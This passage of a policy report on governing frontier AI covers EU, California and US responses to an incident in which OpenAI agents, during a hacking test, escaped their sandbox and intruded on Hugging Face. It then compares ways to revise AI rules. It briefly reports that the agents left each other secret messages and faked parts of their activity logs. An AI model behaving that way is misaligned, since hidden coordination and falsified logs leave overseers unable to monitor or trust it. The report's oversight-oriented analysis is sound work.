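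Both accounts could be true, since Benifei sits in Parliament and the companies briefed the Commission. But the officials gave no dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI informed them weeks before its announcement or that same morning. The same problem arose in September. OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki, but Regnier would not say when. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before confirming it publicly. The public record does not show whether the report met that requirement.

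The July intrusion also raised the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models a company is still testing in-house. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that called this a murky area for enforcement.

Staffing limits how far the Commission can go. The New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people in late September, close to the 36 evaluation staff that Stan reported in July. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request, and testing models is additional work. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he wanted.

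In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the Commission apparently still had no count of incidents four months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

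That month, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter urging the Commission to follow its questions with the rest of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rest largely on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission's defenders could reply that four months is very little time for a new regulator, and that an early recall on thin evidence would have repeated the American mistake. That reply will get weaker through 2027 if the Commission is still only asking questions.

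### California's threshold

California's SB 53 was written for this kind of developer, but it did not require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of the law. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the office later said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

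Only one of SB 53's incident categories, for a model that deceives its own developer, comes close to covering what OpenAI's agents did. According to an outside investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering safety evaluations. The state's reading may still be right, because the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the case is less clear than it seemed at the hearing.

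Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim, which is hard to test. Auditors might have found the weak monitoring beforehand. The shutdown requirement would have helped less, since OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing.

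The gap was at least visible, because an official described it in public less than three weeks after OpenAI came forward. OpenAI then asked the state to widen the law. It is harder to tell whether companies are complying with the parts of SB 53 that do apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Meanwhile, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under older consumer protection and nuisance law.

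### The companies' own policies

The first response was voluntary. In April, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release before any government had ordered it to. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had stopped covering cyberattacks in February, so another company with the same policy could have released the model to everyone. The restriction is therefore better evidence of the judgement of the people in charge than of a working rule.

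The hazard in July came from the test itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them so that the results would be accurate. Safety frameworks, and the laws built on them, call for tests of this kind. These tests become more dangerous as models become more capable, and a framework that treats testing only as a safeguard does not account for this risk.

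OpenAI disclosed the intrusion and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, within limits it set. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion on its own. If it had not, and OpenAI had kept quiet, it is unclear whether any AI-specific rule then in force would have made the intrusion public. Companies that have reported no incidents may have had none, or may have decided not to disclose those they had.

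The table counts days from Fable 5's release for the export order and from OpenAI's 21 July announcement for the EU and California.

| Regime | Time to first action | Legal basis | Effect by early December | Was any gap visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | 3 days | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Both models offline for everyone at first; Mythos 5 back for selected US organisations after two weeks, Fable 5 back worldwide after nearly three; a new classifier and four undertakings | Yes, once Bloomberg published the letter. An informal request to OpenAI was much less visible |
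| EU rules for general-purpose models | 34 days, or 22 from the start of the powers | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Questions to more than 30 companies, testing by ENISA, talk of recalls | Partly. The dispute over in-house testing is public, but the dates of incident reports are not |
| California's SB 53 | No report required | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | None on the intrusion itself | Yes. A state official described it after 20 days |
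| California's older laws | Investigation within about 7 weeks; lawsuit after 118 days | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | Subpoena and a pending lawsuit | Yes, through the court filings |
| Company policies | Before release, for Mythos Preview | None | Restricted access, voluntary disclosure, a limited outside investigation | Often not. The attack of May came out in September |

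## Revising rules and detecting that they have stopped working

The gap in SB 53 that let the Hugging Face intrusion go unreported became public within weeks, but only California's legislature can close it. How well a regime keeps up with AI depends partly on how it can change its rules and partly on whether anyone notices that they need changing.

### Six ways to change a rule

New legislation can change any part of a law, but it is usually slow. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, though the Digital Omnibus took only eight. Either Parliament or the Council can block an EU law. In California, either house can block a bill, and the governor can veto it.

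A delegated act is quicker. The European Commission drafts it, consults national experts and adopts it. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. They can reject the text but not edit it. Nine months is a reasonable guess for the whole process, including drafting and consultation.

The Commission can issue guidance alone, and nobody can veto it. In 2025, the Commission used guidance to raise its threshold for general-purpose models tenfold in less than three months. But guidance can only interpret the law, and a court may interpret the law differently.

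A review clause sets a date for examining a rule but does not change the rule. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that a company can apply before it trains a model, which favours measuring compute over testing capabilities. If a new kind of model had appeared in January 2026, the department might recommend a change in January 2027, the legislature might pass it that autumn, and it would normally take effect in January 2028.

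A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so deadlock favors the law's opponents. In March 2020, for example, a US power to collect business records in terrorism investigations lapsed because Congress had not renewed it in time. Sunset clauses may be a good way to limit surveillance, but if a safety duty had one, the companies it binds could escape it just by blocking the renewal.

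Finally, a law can refer to a technical standard that a committee keeps up to date. The EU chose this method for high-risk systems, and 39 months after the Commission requested the standards, companies still could not use them. US federal rules generally incorporate one edition of a standard, so when the committee publishes a better one, the old edition stays binding until the agency adopts the new one.

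### How far AI moves in the meantime

The compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, and the size of the largest training run has been growing about 4.6-fold a year. If both trends hold, over a delay of t years the compute needed falls by a factor of 3^t and the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6^t.

| Method | Delay | Fall in compute needed for a given capability | Growth in largest training run |
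|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Fast amendment, such as the Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Delegated act (estimate) | 9 months | 2.3-fold | 3.1-fold |
| SB 53 review followed by a bill | 24 months | 9-fold | 21-fold |
| New law, or new EU standards | 39 months | 36-fold | about 140-fold |

Officials can revise guidance almost fast enough to keep a compute threshold current. The threshold would drift by less than a factor of two while they rewrote it, which is within the margin of error between the two usual ways of estimating training compute. Passing a new law takes far too long. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Commission proposed the law would take about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the time the law was published.

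These delays start when somebody decides to act, and noticing the problem can take longer than fixing it. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) suggests that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months and agree in advance on triggers that automatically tighten controls when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. That would remove the delay in deciding, but someone would still have to detect the capability, and Xavier has not tested the proposal.

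### The Montreal Protocol's two speeds

The treaty that protects the ozone layer has a fast procedure for chemicals it already lists and a slow one for new chemicals. The fast one, called *adjustment*, is in Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987):

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the governments meet.
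3. The governments try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change normally takes effect six months after formal notice. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed both adjustments and an amendment in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments took effect ten months later, in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment took nearly nineteen months, according to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1992). A later set of adjustments, agreed in December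 1995, took eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the late 1990s. After two adjustments, they had to stop almost entirely by 1996.

Several things helped governments revise the Montreal Protocol. The assessments gave them a regular reason to reconsider the rules, and a fund paid developing countries' costs. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell the substitutes. Most importantly, the tonnage of each chemical was a reliable measure of harm. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, whereas the capability a developer gets from 10^25 FLOP rises every year.

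The Montreal Protocol's fast adjustment procedure also would not help with every change in AI. Lowering a compute limit would resemble an adjustment, but covering a new type of model would be more like adding a new chemical, which is slow under the Protocol too.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the company makes them. A company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. Because AI software may improve several times a year, the company can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its first application.

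The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks a company to describe its planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The company needs a new submission for any change that is outside the plan or fails the plan's tests, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

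Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training and checked that it did no worse than the old version within particular groups of patients.

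A company that avoids one new submission might save about five months. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median review time of 162 days across all 168 such devices from 2024. Only 28 of the devices had a plan, perhaps partly because the FDA's guidance was new.

The method works because the FDA can refuse to let a device onto the market, which gives companies a strong reason to write a precise plan. Each device also has a particular job, so a company can test whether an update is any worse at diagnosing fibrosis, for example. Nobody can show that an update to a general-purpose model leaves it no more dangerous at any of the tasks it can do.

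A frontier safety framework already resembles a device maker's change plan, but the FDA has to approve the device maker's plan, and the company cannot then rewrite it alone. SB 53 does not give any regulator the power to approve a frontier developer's framework or its revisions.

The FDA may also find generative AI harder to regulate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the agency had authorised no generative AI devices, and takes this as a sign that it may lack the tools to evaluate them. The agency's August discussion paper on the subject (FDA, 2026) drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

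It is still unclear how to regulate updates when a language model judges which one is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The discussion paper does not settle what evidence an update chosen this way needs, and the article proposes an independent clinical evaluation. The FDA can at least work this out before it authorises the devices, whereas the Commission had to start with models that millions of people were already using.

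### Why powers to revise go unused

The Commission has been able to change its 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act since 2024 and has not done so, which suggests that a quick procedure is not enough to get a rule revised. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that routinely update old rules as knowledge improves. A programme counted as *planned adaptation* if it had committed in advance to reconsider the rule and systematically gathered new evidence for that purpose.

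The researchers examined 32 initiatives, and only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to change a rule.

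Air pollution was the clearest success. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency often ran late and began several reviews only after someone sued. But by 2010 it had changed the standard for particles three times. It had also changed what it measured, from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres and then those under 2.5, because research had linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness. A compute threshold may need the same kind of revision, since a new number will not help if compute stops predicting danger.

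Congress paid for much of that research, giving the EPA considerably more than it had asked for. By contrast, scientists used to review US nutrition guidelines about every five years, but after core funding ended in 1995 they did so only when they could find sponsors for a particular nutrient.

In all five programmes, the push to revise came from outside the agency. Officials told the researchers that writing new rules already stretched their budgets and that they could not afford to re-examine old ones. The survey was small and informal, and it did not directly test why agencies revise. Still, its cases suggest that agencies seldom use a power to revise unless they also have a duty and a budget to do so.

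All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. SB 53 does the same and sets a yearly deadline, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation. In the EU, the Commission itself decides when the compute threshold needs an update.

### Signs that a rule has stopped working

A regulator could watch four numbers for early warning of a quiet failure.

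The most direct measure is the share of intended targets that the rule still covers. Suppose a law is meant for every model that can write working malware. Testers find 40 such models, and 30 of them are above the law's compute threshold, so it covers 75%. A year later they find 120, of which 48 are above the threshold, so coverage has fallen to 40%. But the regulator's register has grown from 30 models to 48, so anyone who looked only at the register would think coverage had improved.

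For the second number, a regulator compares the filings it receives with the filings it should expect. New York had no estimate of expected filings for Local Law 144, but it could have made one by inspecting a random sample of employers. If 50 of 200 randomly chosen employers use a covered tool, a city with 8,000 employers should expect about 2,000 filings. If it receives 120, something is wrong with the law or with compliance.

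Third, a regulator can count the incidents it first learns about from outside its own reporting system. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, while journalists and researchers find 15, and five appear on both lists. The reporting system caught a third of what the outsiders found. If it catches a third of everything, the true total is about 60:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that the two lists are independent, so if journalists mostly follow up incidents that companies have already disclosed, the estimate will be too low.

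Outside measurement exposed a failure of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No comparable measurement exists for undeclared AI incidents, so regulators depend more on people who come forward. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms after release, partly because it would show where existing authorities need new powers. Informants also need protection. In November 2026 the EU's procedural rules for the AI Office's enforcement against AI systems were still in draft, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* called for stronger safeguards for third parties who give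 the Commission information.

The final number is the time since the last review. It is the easiest to find, but it is the weakest evidence because an agency can complete a review without learning anything. It would be better to count only reviews in which the agency gathered new evidence, as McCray and colleagues did.

### When paperwork grows and practice does not

Filings can also rise while a rule fails. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The law was vague about what compliance required, so employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these changed how people were treated, while others were mostly symbolic. Judges increasingly accepted these measures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped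 to write the standard that courts held them to.

The same could happen with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, because both ask companies to write their own frameworks. If every large developer publishes a similar one, a court may come to treat following that format as what a careful company does.

For AI, researchers can describe the paperwork much better than its effects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry. Companies have adopted more guidelines, toolkits and documentation, and responsible AI work has become more routine, but staff often still lack the training and support to do it well. The evidence is largely what employees told researchers, since 106 of the studies used interviews, while three observed people in their workplace and two ran controlled experiments. The review recommends rules that hold companies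 accountable for substance over procedure. Enforcing such rules would require someone to check, for example, whether a risk assessment led a company to change or delay a product.

### The case against easy revision

Rules that are easy to revise make it harder for companies to plan. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. Frequent changes also make enforcement harder, since companies have less reason to spend money complying with a duty that may soon disappear.

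Every revision is also another chance to lobby. A large developer can send lawyers to a consultation every six months, while a charity with two policy staff may manage one a year. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid reopening old rules for this reason, even rules they dislike.

The most serious objection is that a regulator who can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly. One answer is to make loosening harder, for example by letting the regulator tighten a threshold by guidance but requiring a new law to relax it. This would protect a rule from a regulator under industry pressure, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. The Commission could correct its first draft threshold for general-purpose models within three months only because it was free to loosen the figure.

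### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questions. Researchers from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki invited 203 specialists in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 people. Eighteen of the 22 thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments over the next ten years. About a third expected the AI Act's risk-based approach to be future-proof, a quarter did not, and the rest were neutral.

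In the second round, 18 people rated how important various measures were for keeping European AI law up to date. Fifteen considered enforcement resources important, and 12 of them gave this the top mark. Fourteen considered updates through delegated and implementing acts important, and 11 a technology-neutral definition of AI. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last with nine. Four in five respondents opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

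The panel was small, and only two first-round respondents and one second-round respondent came from industry, which probably affected the answer on self-regulation. The panel also met before reasoning models arrived. In most Delphi studies, experts see the group's earlier answers and can change their own, but these researchers shared only general findings and let new people join the second round.

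The answer on resources matches what McCray and colleagues found in American agencies. The Commission's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. Five of the 19 second-round respondents worked for the Commission or Parliament and may have had an interest in larger budgets. But 13 came from universities, think tanks and other non-profit groups, so self-interest is unlikely to explain most of the agreement.
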